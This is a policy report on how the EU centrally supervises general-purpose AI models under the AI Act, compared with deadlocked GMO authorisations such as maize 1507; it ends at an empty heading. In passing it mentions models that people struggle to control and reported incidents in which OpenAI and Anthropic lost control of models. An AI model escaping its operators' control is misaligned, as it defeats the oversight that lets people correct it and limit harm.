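# Centralized EU oversight of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act

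## Who decides what in the EU, and where AI models fit

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its articles concern AI systems, which are products and services built with AI, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. National regulators do most of the enforcement for these systems. Chapter V concerns general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which companies can build into many different systems. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. The European Commission alone supervises the companies that provide these models.

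The EU has put the Commission in charge of a contested technology before. When a company wants to market a genetically modified organism (GMO), such as an insect-resistant maize, the Commission formally decides whether to allow it, but national governments vote first. For years those votes produced no majority for or against, which delayed decisions. Governments could delay decisions on frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, in the same way only where those decisions need their votes.

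### Institutions, acts and majorities

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and applies many of them. The Council brings together ministers from the 27 national governments, and voters elect the European Parliament directly. A proposal like the AI Act becomes law only if Parliament and the Council agree on the same text. Because that text never covers everything, they usually leave some of the detail to the Commission. The EU treaties give them two instruments for doing this, and national governments have much more say over one than the other.

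With a delegated act, the Commission changes or supplements non-essential parts of a law. Article 290 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016) sets the conditions. The law must define the aims, content, scope and duration of the power, and it can give Parliament and the Council the right to object to an individual act or revoke the power altogether. To do either, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, not only of those present, and the Council needs a qualified majority. Under the AI Act, the Commission must consult experts from every member state before it adopts a delegated act, but the experts have no vote. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. If neither objects, the act enters into force.

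Implementing acts, under Article 291, set out how a law is applied in detail without changing it. Member states are primarily responsible for applying EU law, as EUR-Lex's *The European Union’s secondary law* explains, and the Commission gets the power only where conditions have to be uniform across the Union. Governments therefore supervise the Commission more closely, through a committee of member-state representatives that reviews its draft and is chaired by a Commission official. GMO authorisations and implementing acts under the AI Act both follow the examination procedure, in which the committee votes by qualified majority. If a qualified majority supports the draft, the Commission adopts it. If a qualified majority opposes it, the Commission can't adopt it, at least at that stage. If there is neither, the committee has given "no opinion", and the next section uses the case of a maize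 variety to show what happens then.

A qualified majority requires at least 55% of member states (15 of the 27) to vote in favour, and those states must represent at least 65% of the EU's population, according to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*. Any 13 governments can therefore block a proposal, however small their countries. A smaller group can block it if its members represent more than 35% of the population, but the group must include at least four states. France, Germany and Italy therefore cannot block a proposal by themselves, even though they have nearly half of the EU's people.

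An abstention does not count towards the qualified majority needed to pass a proposal. The Council describes it as a vote against, which is right when the only question is whether the proposal passes. In a committee, however, rejecting a draft also takes a qualified majority, and an abstention does not count towards that either. A government that would rather not take a public position can therefore abstain and help produce a deadlock without opposing the draft.

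The effect is reversed for delegated acts. The Council votes on whether to object, and because an objection is not a Commission proposal, it needs what the Council calls a reinforced qualified majority: at least 72% of member states (20 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU population. Each abstention makes that threshold harder to reach, and so makes the Commission's act more likely to enter into force. Divided governments can therefore stall an implementing act but can't stop a delegated act, though Parliament can still do so on its own.

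A third route, which may matter most for AI models, is a Commission decision addressed to a single company. Such a decision takes effect once the Commission notifies the company, which can challenge it at the EU's Court of Justice. Governments vote on it beforehand only if the underlying law requires them to. The GMO rules do require this, so an authorisation goes to a committee even though it concerns one product from one applicant.

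### What a provider must do, and what it need not wait for

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a marked-up text of the Act as it stands since the amending regulation of July 2026. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must do four things:

- keep technical documentation on the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it to the authorities on request;
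- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers of open-source models with public weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are exempt from the first two duties unless the model presents systemic risk, the Act's top tier. The Act presumes that a model does so if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (a computer's basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate models as presenting systemic risk.

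Article 55 adds heavier duties for providers of systemic-risk models. The provider must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack. Following a voluntary code of practice is one way to show compliance. A provider that follows neither the code nor a European standard must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

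According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes a guide to the Act, these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Enforcement is now under way. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026.

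A company does not need a licence or other official approval before it sells a general-purpose AI model in the EU, even if the model is one of the most powerful. Articles 51 to 55 contain no application, vote or waiting period. A few provisions, discussed next, look a little like approval.

A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before releasing a model, but the provider makes that appointment itself. A provider whose model meets the systemic-risk condition must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting it, or of learning that it will. The Commission may hear about a model while it is still in training, but the provider does not have to wait for a reply before releasing it. If the provider argues that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size and the Commission rejects the argument, the provider faces heavier duties, not a ban on sale. Providers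 outside the code must submit their methods "for assessment by the Commission", but release does not depend on the outcome.

The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as certain tools for recruitment or policing, to go through a conformity assessment before they reach the market. For some of these systems, an independent body carries out the assessment. For general-purpose AI models, the legislators chose supervision after release instead. The Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

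### The bodies of the AI Act

Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V". The Commission must entrust this work to the AI Office. Under the Act, the Office is a function of the Commission rather than a separate agency, and every reference to it means the Commission. Several other bodies have similar names but very different powers.

| Body | Members | What it can do about a model | What it cannot do |
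|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Commission staff | Monitor providers, request documents, run evaluations | Act as an authority separate from the Commission |
| AI Board | One representative per member state | Advise the Commission and give opinions on warnings about models | Veto or order a measure against a provider |
| AI Committee | Representatives of the member states, with a Commission chair | Vote on draft implementing acts | Vote on a fine or a withdrawal in a single case |
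| Scientific panel | Independent experts whom the Commission selects | Send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert | Order a provider to do anything |
| Market surveillance authorities | National regulators of AI systems | Ask the Commission to use its powers over a model | Enforce Chapter V themselves |

The AI Board is easily confused with the AI Committee because the same 27 governments send people to both. A member state chairs the Board, and the AI Office runs its secretariat and attends without voting. The Commission must consult the Board before evaluating a model, but it could go ahead even if every representative objected. It must also inform the Board before acting on a qualified alert.

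The AI Committee, created by Article 98, votes only where another article of the Act refers back to Article 98(2). In the parts of the Act that deal with models, such references apply to the Commission's powers to set up the scientific panel and to lay down detailed rules for evaluations and the procedure for fines. They do not apply when the Commission designates a model as posing systemic risk, demands documents, opens an evaluation, asks for a withdrawal or imposes a fine. Through the committee, governments therefore vote on some of the general rules but not on individual cases. A stalled general rule could still hold up individual cases if the Commission needed that rule before it could act, and later sections examine whether it did.

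The scientific panel is advisory, but it can force the AI Office to decide whether to use its powers. According to the Future of Life Institute's guide, a simple majority of the panel's members can issue a qualified alert, and the AI Office then has two weeks to make that decision. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also lodge a complaint with the AI Office.

National authorities can ask the Commission to act against a model provider when this is necessary and proportionate for their own work on AI systems. Member states had to name these authorities and a single point of contact by 2 August 2025, but Marcelin reports that in March 2026 the Commission's list of contacts had entries for only eight of the 27.

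### How supervision came to sit in Brussels

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021, published a year and a half before ChatGPT's release, had no chapter on general-purpose models. When negotiators for the Council and Parliament struck a deal in December 2023, the Council's press release listed rules for powerful general-purpose models, and "some enforcement powers at EU level", among the main additions to that proposal. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Council of the EU summary of AI Act agreement* (2023) reproduces the press release in full.

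The additions nearly failed. On 18 November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models, roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. According to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), which drew on a copy seen by Reuters, the three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no sanctions at first, and argued that the risk lay in applications of AI rather than in the technology. With the support of one more government, they could have blocked the law in the Council. Parliament opposed their proposal. Axel Voss, a German member, wrote, "We cannot close our eyes to the risks," in a post quoted by Fortune (2023).

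Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said on 15 November that the talks might move forward if the text left foundation models to a future AI body and to implementing acts. He added that he did not want this outcome, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. The negotiators instead wrote the duties of model providers into the law. Under the option Benifei described, those duties might have depended on committee votes, much as GMO authorisations do.

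Negotiators reached the deal on 9 December 2023, after three days of talks. France and Germany kept asking for looser rules on the most powerful models into the new year, but the member states' ambassadors endorsed the text on 2 February 2024, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. The Council of the EU gave its final approval on 21 May, according to its *Timeline artificial intelligence*.

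The 2023 dispute was about whether binding rules should exist, and hardly about who should enforce them. Even the three governments, in their paper, proposed a European body to draw up guidelines, and the reports of the dispute don't show them asking for 27 national supervisors. That may be why the official reasons for centralizing enforcement are so thin. In its press release, the Council cites the "obvious need" to enforce the model rules at EU level but doesn't explain it. The Act's own explanation, in Recital 162, is a single clause saying that the Commission should have the powers so as to make the best use of "centralised Union expertise and synergies".

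Neither the recital nor the press release mentions deadlock among governments or the GDPR, the EU data protection law that national authorities enforce. The comparison with the GDPR comes from outside commentators. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, argues that the Commission avoids the fragmentation that slowed GDPR enforcement by imposing fines directly. This is a plausible description of what the design does, but neither text supports it as an explanation of why the legislators chose that design.

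The legislators' stated reason for central supervision was expertise, but a central supervisor can pool scarce specialists only if it hires them. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people just before its powers began. Christoph cites a recommendation from the organisation Pour Demain for at least 160 staff to supervise models by 2030. A staff shortage can delay a decision just as a deadlocked vote can, without any government acting to cause it. At least one government has since asked for closer EU supervision. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, notes that Hungary proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories.

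### Four questions for every case

The sections that follow take up particular decisions, some that the EU has taken and some that it could take, and put the same questions to each:

1. Who starts the decision?
2. Whose vote does it need?
3. What happens if no majority forms?
4. Is the product on sale in the meantime?

The effect of a deadlock depends on whether a product needs authorisation before it can be sold. A GMO crop does, so when governments failed to agree on one, it was not sold or planted and the company had to wait. A general-purpose AI model does not need authorisation, and its provider decides when to release it. If a decision to restrict the model stalls, customers can go on using it.

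Governments that were wary of GMOs could get much of what they wanted by abstaining, but abstaining gets a government that is wary of a frontier model nothing, because the model stays on the market unless somebody acts. Deadlock would be more useful to a government that wants to protect a domestic AI company, but only if the Commission's next step needs the member states' votes.

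## Authorising genetically modified crops: the case of maize 1507

Nobody may sell or plant a genetically modified crop in the EU without an authorisation, which companies can apply for under two laws. Regulation 1829/2003 covers food and animal feed, and companies mostly use it for imported crops. Directive 2001/18 covers the release of GMOs into the environment, including planting them in European fields. The two procedures begin differently but end in the same kind of vote.

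### From application to vote

Under the regulation, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU agency that assesses risks in food, examines the application. It consults the national authorities and publishes an opinion on whether the crop is safe. The public can comment on this opinion. The Commission then drafts a decision and submits it to a standing committee in which every member state has a representative.

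Under the directive, the company applies to the authority of one member state, which writes an assessment report. The Commission sends the report to the other governments, which can object. If they and the Commission cannot settle the objections within 105 days, the decision moves to EU level, where the Commission can ask EFSA for an opinion before taking a draft decision to a committee of member states. The directive allows 120 days for this stage, not counting the time the Commission spends waiting for EFSA or for information from the company.

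Both committees now follow the examination procedure. The rules for a vote without a qualified majority either way are in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011). Under Article 5(4), the Commission may adopt a draft on which the committee has given no opinion, except in three situations:

- the draft deals with tax, financial services, health or safety (of people, animals or plants), or a kind of trade restriction called a definitive multilateral safeguard measure;
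- the law that gives the Commission its power rules out adoption without an opinion;
- a simple majority of the committee's members opposes the draft, which today means 14 of the 27 governments.

GMO authorisations fall under the first exception because they concern health. Those under Directive 2001/18 also fall under the second, because the directive predates the 2011 regulation and refers to an earlier committee procedure. Article 13 of the regulation treats every law that refers to that procedure as if it ruled out adoption without an opinion. The same exceptions determine how much a missing majority matters for draft rules under the AI Act.

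When an exception applies, the Commission cannot adopt the draft immediately. It can bring an amended version back to the same committee within two months, or send the original to the appeal committee within one month. Governments usually send more senior people to the appeal committee, which a Commission official also chairs. The appeal committee must meet within six weeks of the referral and give its opinion within two months. Article 6 sets out what happens after that.

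| Result of the vote | First committee | Appeal committee |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified majority for | Commission must adopt | Commission must adopt |
| Qualified majority against | Commission may not adopt, but can amend the draft or appeal | Commission may not adopt |
| No opinion | Commission may adopt, unless one of the three exceptions applies | Commission may adopt |

Apart from a special rule for multilateral safeguard measures, the exceptions do not apply in the appeal committee. Fourteen governments can therefore force a second vote on a draft, but they can't block it there unless they also make up a qualified majority. On sensitive subjects such as food safety, the Commission is to avoid "as far as possible" going against a predominant position in the appeal committee, but this instruction appears in a recital, an explanatory passage with no binding force of its own.

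If the vote on appeal is deadlocked, the Commission may therefore authorise the crop but does not have to. This discretion mattered more than the votes in the case of maize 1507.

### Maize 1507 and the Commission's delay

The American seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred developed maize 1507 to resist the corn borer, a moth whose larvae tunnel into the stalks, and to survive the herbicide glufosinate. On 6 July 2001, Pioneer applied to the Spanish authority for permission to sell the maize for cultivation. The General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court (Seventh Chamber)* (2013) gives the history of the application up to that year. Spain reported in August 2003 that it had found no scientific evidence of a risk. Other governments objected, and talks with them ended in May 2004 without agreement. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) gave a favourable opinion in January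 2005 and confirmed it in November 2006.

The Commission then did not put a proposal to a vote for more than two years. Pioneer formally called on it to act in January 2007 and sued it that May. In January 2009, the Commission called a committee meeting, and the General Court (the lower of the EU's two main courts) closed the case without a ruling. The committee met on 25 February 2009 but reached no qualified majority for or against.

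A Council decision of 1999 still governed such votes, and there was no appeal committee. After a deadlock, the Commission had to send its draft to the Council "without delay". Ministers then had three months to adopt or reject it by qualified majority. If they did neither, the Commission had to adopt it. The 1999 text used "shall" where the present one uses "may". The Commission did not send the draft to the Council, and in April 2010 Pioneer sued again.

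In its defence, the Commission argued that ministers would probably have blocked the proposal anyway. It said it needed time to consider its options because so many governments had abstained or voted against. It added that a new Commission was about to take office, so sending the Council a proposal on a single maize might have prejudged a wider debate about growing GMOs in Europe.

The General Court of the European Union rejected all of these arguments. Even by the Commission's own count, the directive's 120 days had run out in March 2007. If the Commission could withhold a draft because it expected to lose the vote, it could block a decision indefinitely and the company would have no remedy. The argument about prejudging the debate was hard to reconcile with the Commission's approval of another GM crop, the Amflora potato, on 2 March 2010. The Commission also relied on newer EFSA opinions,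 which had recommended measures to protect butterflies and moths. The judges answered that GMO research is always developing, and that the Commission could not keep requesting opinions to delay sending the draft. On 26 September 2013 they ruled that the Commission had been in breach of its duty since 1 March 2010.

The Commission decided to send the file to the Council on 6 November 2013, after a debate that Agence Europe's *Commission places MON 1507 maize issue before Council* (2013) describes as lengthy. Almost seven years had passed since EFSA's second opinion. In that time member states had voted once, and the file had otherwise been with the Commission or back at EFSA. Governments had not used any legal power to delay it, but they had shown the Commission how unpopular an approval would be, and the Commission had not hurried to give one.

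### The Council vote of February 2014

Ministers discussed the maize on 11 February 2014. Because the committee had voted before the 2011 regulation took effect, the old procedure still applied. An older voting system also applied, which gave each government a fixed number of votes that roughly reflected its country's size. Approving or rejecting the proposal required 260 of the 352 votes. The present rule, based on 55% of states and 65% of the population, replaced this system in stages between November 2014 and spring 2017.

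Agence Europe's *Despite overwhelming political opposition of Council, TC 1507 will be cultivated* (2014) lists every government's position.

| Position | Governments | Weighted votes |
|---|---|---|
| Against (19) | Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Denmark, France, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia | 210 |
| For (5) | Estonia, Finland, Spain, Sweden, United Kingdom | 77 |
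| Abstaining (4) | Belgium, Czech Republic, Germany, Portugal | 65 |

The opponents were 50 votes short of stopping the maize. DW's *EU allows corn called TC1507* points out that Belgium, Portugal and the Czech Republic, with 12 votes each, could not have closed the gap even together. Germany had 29 votes and could have closed it with any two of those three. By abstaining, it let the proposal survive without publicly committing itself.

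According to Alan Matthews's post on the EU farm policy blog CAP Reform, *GMO decision-making and the potential impact of Brexit* (2017), ministers never held a formal vote, so these figures reflect declared intentions. He also calculates that the opponents would have fallen short under the present rule. The Council had neither adopted nor rejected the proposal. In a statement reproduced in 3tres3's *European Union* (2014), the Council said it was now up to the Commission to authorise the maize.

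Several ministers tried to avoid that outcome. France urged the Commission not to put its proposal to the vote. Hungary read out a 1999 declaration in which the Commission had committed not to go against a predominant position in the Council on sensitive files. Tonio Borg, the commissioner in charge, replied that the declaration was not binding and applied only before the Council voted. He told the ministers that the Commission had to adopt the act, and the Council's legal service backed him. One of its lawyers added, however, that the Commission could still amend or withdraw its proposal until the Council acted.

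### What became of the file

The Commission did not authorise the maize. Researchers had published new papers on the environmental effects of insect-resistant maize, and the Commission asked EFSA whether these papers changed its advice. In 2016 EFSA concluded that they did not.

In the meantime, Parliament and the Council had changed the law to make approval easier for reluctant governments to accept. Directive 2015/412, adopted in March 2015, allows a member state to prevent a GM crop from being grown on its territory even when the EU has authorised it. A government can ask for the authorisation to exclude its territory, or it can ban cultivation on grounds other than the health and environmental risks that EFSA assesses. Governments previously had to rely on safeguard clauses or emergency measures. In September 2015, France asked for its whole territory to be excluded. In all, 19 member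 states excluded all or part of their territory from the cultivation of three maize varieties: 1507, Syngenta's Bt11, and MON810, which was already on the market.

The Commission hoped that governments with a ban at home would stop opposing cultivation elsewhere, and some did. When it put maize 1507 to the standing committee again on 27 January 2017, 8 governments voted for it and 13 against, and the result was again no opinion. CAP Reform reports that since 2014 Italy, Lithuania, the Netherlands and Romania had moved from opposition to support, and Croatia, Malta and Slovakia from opposition to abstention, while Sweden had turned against the maize.

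The opt-out may have helped prolong the deadlock. Nineteen governments had barred cultivation of the maize in some or all of their territory, but at least six of them did not vote against it in Brussels. *Through its silence, the European Commission has been keeping Mon810 maize authorised* (Meunier, 2024) argues that the countries with exclusions were numerous and populous enough to reject a proposal outright. Some had little reason to do so because their own territory was already protected.

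Opposition grew again at the appeal committee on 27 March 2017. According to Greens/EFA, a European Parliament group that opposes the crop, 16 governments voted against maize 1507 and 6 voted for it. The 16 were a simple majority of the 28 member states at the time. A simple majority against would have been enough to bar immediate adoption in the first committee, but it had no legal effect in the appeal committee.

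This second round followed the 2011 regulation. Article 6 makes approval optional, although CAP Reform wrote at the time that the rules would ultimately require the Commission to approve the maize. The directive requires some decision within 120 days, and the 2013 judgment shows that a court will enforce that limit. But the limit helps only a company willing to sue, and Pioneer's two lawsuits had won it one committee vote and one Council debate. Meunier found that the application was still pending before the Commission in November 2024, 23 years after it was filed.

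MON810, an insect-resistant maize from Monsanto (now part of Bayer), went through the same two meetings in 2017. Governments deadlocked again, with 8 in favour and 14 against in the appeal committee. The 8 represented 34.45% of the EU's population, according to FeedNavigator's *Vote against GM crops for cultivation in Europe* (2017). But farmers can still plant MON810 in countries that have not excluded it. It was first authorised in 1998 for ten years, and Monsanto applied for renewal in 2007. Under Regulation 1829/2003, an authorisation continues automatically if it expires before the EU has decided on the renewal, provided the delay is not the holder's fault. The Commission told the French organisation Inf'OGM in October 2024 that it was still considering how to proceed.

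The same deadlock thus kept a new crop off the market while an old one remained on sale. Meunier suspects that the Commission has left the files open to avoid an argument with one side or the other. The Commission has not given this reason, and Inf'OGM, which published the article, campaigns on GMOs.

### Food and feed imports

Governments also deadlock over imported GM food and feed, but the Commission authorises these products after a few weeks or months. In March 2015, for example, the appeal committee gave no opinion on a GM cotton, even though one government had changed its position since the first vote two weeks earlier (European Commission, 2015). In 2018 the appeal committee considered 12 drafts, all on health and consumer policy, and gave no opinion on any of them. The Commission adopted 11, according to Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation.

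On one file in 2024, the first committee voted on 8 July, the appeal committee voted on 3 September, and the authorisation followed on 8 October (European Commission, 2025). On two files from 2026, the Commission decided faster, nine weeks after the first vote. The European Parliament's *Genetically modified maize DP202216 x NK603 x DAS-40278-9 and its sub-combinations* (2026) concerns the first, a new product of the American company Corteva. The Parliament's *Genetically modified maize NK603 × T25* (2026) concerns the second, a renewal for Bayer.

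| | Maize 1507, cultivation | MON810, renewal for cultivation | Corteva maize, new import | NK603 × T25, renewal for import |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | July 2001 | May 2007 | March 2023 | April 2024 |
| First favourable EFSA opinion published | January 2005 | June 2009 | December 2025 | November 2025 |
| First vote | February 2009 | January 2017 | 27 April 2026 | 27 April 2026 |
| Last vote | March 2017 | March 2017 | 2 June 2026 | 2 June 2026 |
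| Commission decision | None by November 2024 | None by November 2024 | 29 June 2026 | 29 June 2026 |
| On the market meanwhile | No | Yes | No | Yes |

For the Corteva maize, the scientific assessment took much longer than the political stage. Corteva waited almost three years for EFSA to publish its opinion, while the two votes and the Commission's decision took only the last nine weeks. If governments had approved the maize in April, Corteva would have waited perhaps two months less.

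While the application to grow maize 1507 was stuck, the EU allowed imports of it for food and feed. Pioneer and its partner Dow applied to renew that permission in February 2015. Governments deadlocked over the renewal in September 2017 and again in October, and Parliament then asked the European Commission to withdraw the draft decision. The Commission refused in its *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution of 24 October 2017* (2018), arguing that Regulation 1829/2003 obliges it to take a final decision on every application.

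A duty to decide does not fully explain why the Commission authorises imports but delays decisions on cultivation, since it could also meet that duty by refusing. In July 2024 it renewed the permission to import MON810, but it has left the renewal for cultivation undecided, even though that falls under the same regulation. The difference seems to depend on what the Commission is prepared to defend politically, and crops in European fields are harder to defend than imported feed.

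Parliament adopted 74 resolutions objecting to these authorisations in its two terms between 2014 and 2024, and had adopted two dozen more by the time it objected to the two decisions of June 2026. None of these resolutions could stop an authorisation, because under the 2011 regulation Parliament can only tell the Commission that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers. The Commission must then review the draft and explain what it will do, but it can keep the text unchanged.

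The committee votes, in contrast, are compulsory, even when the result is predictable. Hungary challenged the Commission's approval of the Amflora potato, and the General Court annulled it in December 2013 (General Court of the European Union, *The General Court has annulled the Commission's decisions concerning authorisation to place*, 2013). Hungary had attacked EFSA's science, but according to Ehnert's *From Procrastination to Procedural Perfectionism* (2017), the judges did not rule on the science and raised a procedural fault that Hungary had not argued. The Commission had obtained a new EFSA opinion and changed its drafts without putting them to the committees again. A government in the minority can therefore have an authorisation annulled if the Commission skips a vote, even one that would probably have ended in deadlock.

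### Attempts to change the vote

In a February 2017 reform proposal, the European Commission complained that votes under the 2011 regulation had never produced a qualified majority for or against authorising a GMO, and that the appeal committee had always repeated the first committee's result. The Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, had objected that it was not right for the law to force the Commission to authorise GMOs that most governments opposed. He overstated the obligation, but ministers could indeed abstain and leave the Commission to take the blame.

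In 2015 the Commission proposed letting member states opt out of the use of GM food and feed, as they already could for cultivation. Parliament rejected that plan in October. The 2017 proposal, COM(2017) 85, instead dealt with voting in the appeal committee. Only votes for or against would have counted towards the majority, and the public would have learned how each government voted. After a deadlock, the Commission could have called a second meeting, this time with ministers, or asked the Council for a non-binding opinion.

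The new way of counting could have changed results. Four governments abstained in the February 2014 vote on maize 1507, and 19 of the other 24 opposed it. With the abstainers left out, those 19 represented about 68% of the population, by a rough calculation from figures of the time. This is slightly more than the 65% that the present rule requires, so the proposal would have failed, which would have removed the Commission's supposed duty to authorise the maize.

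Parliament thought the plan was too weak. In its October 2017 resolution on maize 1507, it asked the Commission to withdraw any draft GMO authorisation on which the committee gave no opinion. An abstention would then have had the same effect as a vote against. Since no GMO had ever won a qualified majority, new authorisations would probably have stopped. Parliament was still making this demand in July 2026.

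Neither version has become law. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (October 2025) still describes the 2011 voting rules. The deadlocks of April and June 2026 ended the same way as the earlier ones.

The EU has since adopted a law that removes the vote for some crops instead of reforming it. The law takes many plants bred with new genomic techniques, such as gene editing, out of the GMO authorisation procedure, which requires a committee vote on each product. The Council backed it by qualified majority on 21 April 2026, as Inf'OGM's *EU Council approves deregulation of GMOs/NGTs* (2026) reports, and Parliament gave its final approval on 17 June, according to GMWatch's *Reactions to EU deregulation of new GMOs* (2026). Maize 1507 contains a gene from a bacterium, so it does not qualify.

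## Deciding which models count as posing systemic risk

The EU decides whether a frontier model presents systemic risk, but not whether it may go on sale. If a model does present systemic risk, its provider has the heavier duties of Article 55. The European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. Its examples include models that make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and autonomous models that people struggle to control.

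### Crossing the compute threshold

Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models so far, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act uses computing power as a stand-in for those capabilities and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. In early 2025, the Commission estimated that such a training run cost tens of millions of euros.

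The two-week limit for notification in the European Commission's *Article 52* runs from the day a company knows that it will cross the threshold, which can be months before the model exists. A company that settles on 1 March on a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations, due to finish in July, must notify by 15 March. The legislators' reasoning, given in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, is that training on this scale takes a lot of planning and companies allocate the computing power in advance. The Commission took the same view in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025).

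The classification follows from the Act itself, so no government vote or Commission decision is needed at this stage. If the company does not notify the Commission about the model but the Commission finds out about it, the Commission can designate it as presenting systemic risk.

The company can submit arguments against the classification with its notification. It has to show that the model's specific characteristics mean it "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks, despite its size. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says the guidelines let the company base this case on the model's capabilities. It might, for example, show that the model performs well below the best ones on standard tests. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the guidelines with an earlier working paper, adds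 that the provider bears the burden of proof and that the Commission's Rules of Procedure govern the process.

The Commission judges these arguments without a committee vote and must reject them if it finds them insufficiently substantiated. Article 52 gives it no deadline for answering, so a company could wait a long time. Unlike Pioneer with maize 1507, the company can sell its model while it waits, but it probably can't drop the heavier duties, since the presumption holds until the Commission accepts that the model is an exception.

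### Designating a model below the threshold

Some models may pose systemic risks even though their training used less computing power than the Act's threshold. The Commission mentions models with a very large reach and models with scaffolding, which is software that lets a model work through a task in steps or use other programs. The Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

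The European Commission must apply the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act for either kind of designation. These include the results of capability evaluations, the number of users, how far the model can scale, and which tools it can use. The Commission notes that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). The Act doesn't assign weights to the criteria or require a minimum score, which leaves the Commission a lot of room for judgment.

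Governments have no vote on a designation. A provider that disagrees can ask for a reassessment, but only six months or more after the decision, and only with objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since. The Commission must take the request into account but can decline to reopen the case. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again. Article 52 gives this right only to providers of models that the Commission has designated under Annex XIII. A provider whose model crossed the compute threshold and whose arguments the Commission rejected could still go to court.

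The scientific panel gives people outside the Commission a formal way to start the process. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, it can issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for the top tier. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 members, so an alert needs 31 votes. The AI Office has two weeks to respond once it receives a complete alert. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which set up the panel, lets the Office ask for more information at any point before it decides, and the alert then counts as incomplete until the answer arrives.

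National governments did vote on that regulation, an implementing act that the Commission adopted in March 2025 in line with the AI Committee's opinion. A deadlock in that vote could have delayed the panel and therefore any alerts, but not designations, because the Commission doesn't need an alert to designate a model.

Even without a deadlock, the panel took a long time to start. The Commission appointed the panel's members in June 2026, fifteen months after adopting the regulation. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, reports that the panel has since suggested questions for the AI Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which the companies lost control of models. It does not mention any qualified alert.

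The Commission does not appear to have announced any designation by then, or any dispute with a provider over classification. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" that the AI Office has held with providers since 2025, and a disagreement about a model's status could easily stay private in those talks. A designation is harder to keep private, because the Commission must publish and update a list of systemic-risk models.

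### Changing the threshold by delegated act

Governments have more say when the Commission changes the rules than when it applies them to one model. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and Article 52 allows it to amend the Annex XIII criteria in the same way. For example, it could raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 or add further thresholds.

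Under Article 97, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI* gives in its amended form, the Commission holds these powers for five years from 1 August 2024. It must report on its use of them at least nine months before the period ends. The powers renew automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end of the period, which currently means by about the end of April 2029.

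After consulting the national experts, the Commission notifies Parliament and the Council of its act. They then have three months to object, compared with the usual two in the Council of the EU's *Implementing and delegated acts*, and either can extend the period by another three months. The act can take effect sooner if both say they won't object. Until it takes effect, the old threshold applies and every model stays on sale.

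The European Parliament or the Council can revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts at any time. Acts already in force would remain valid, but the Commission could not adopt new ones, and the threshold in force at the time would stay until legislators changed the Act. Revocation would therefore not help a government that thinks the 10^25 threshold is too low.

### How many governments it takes to object

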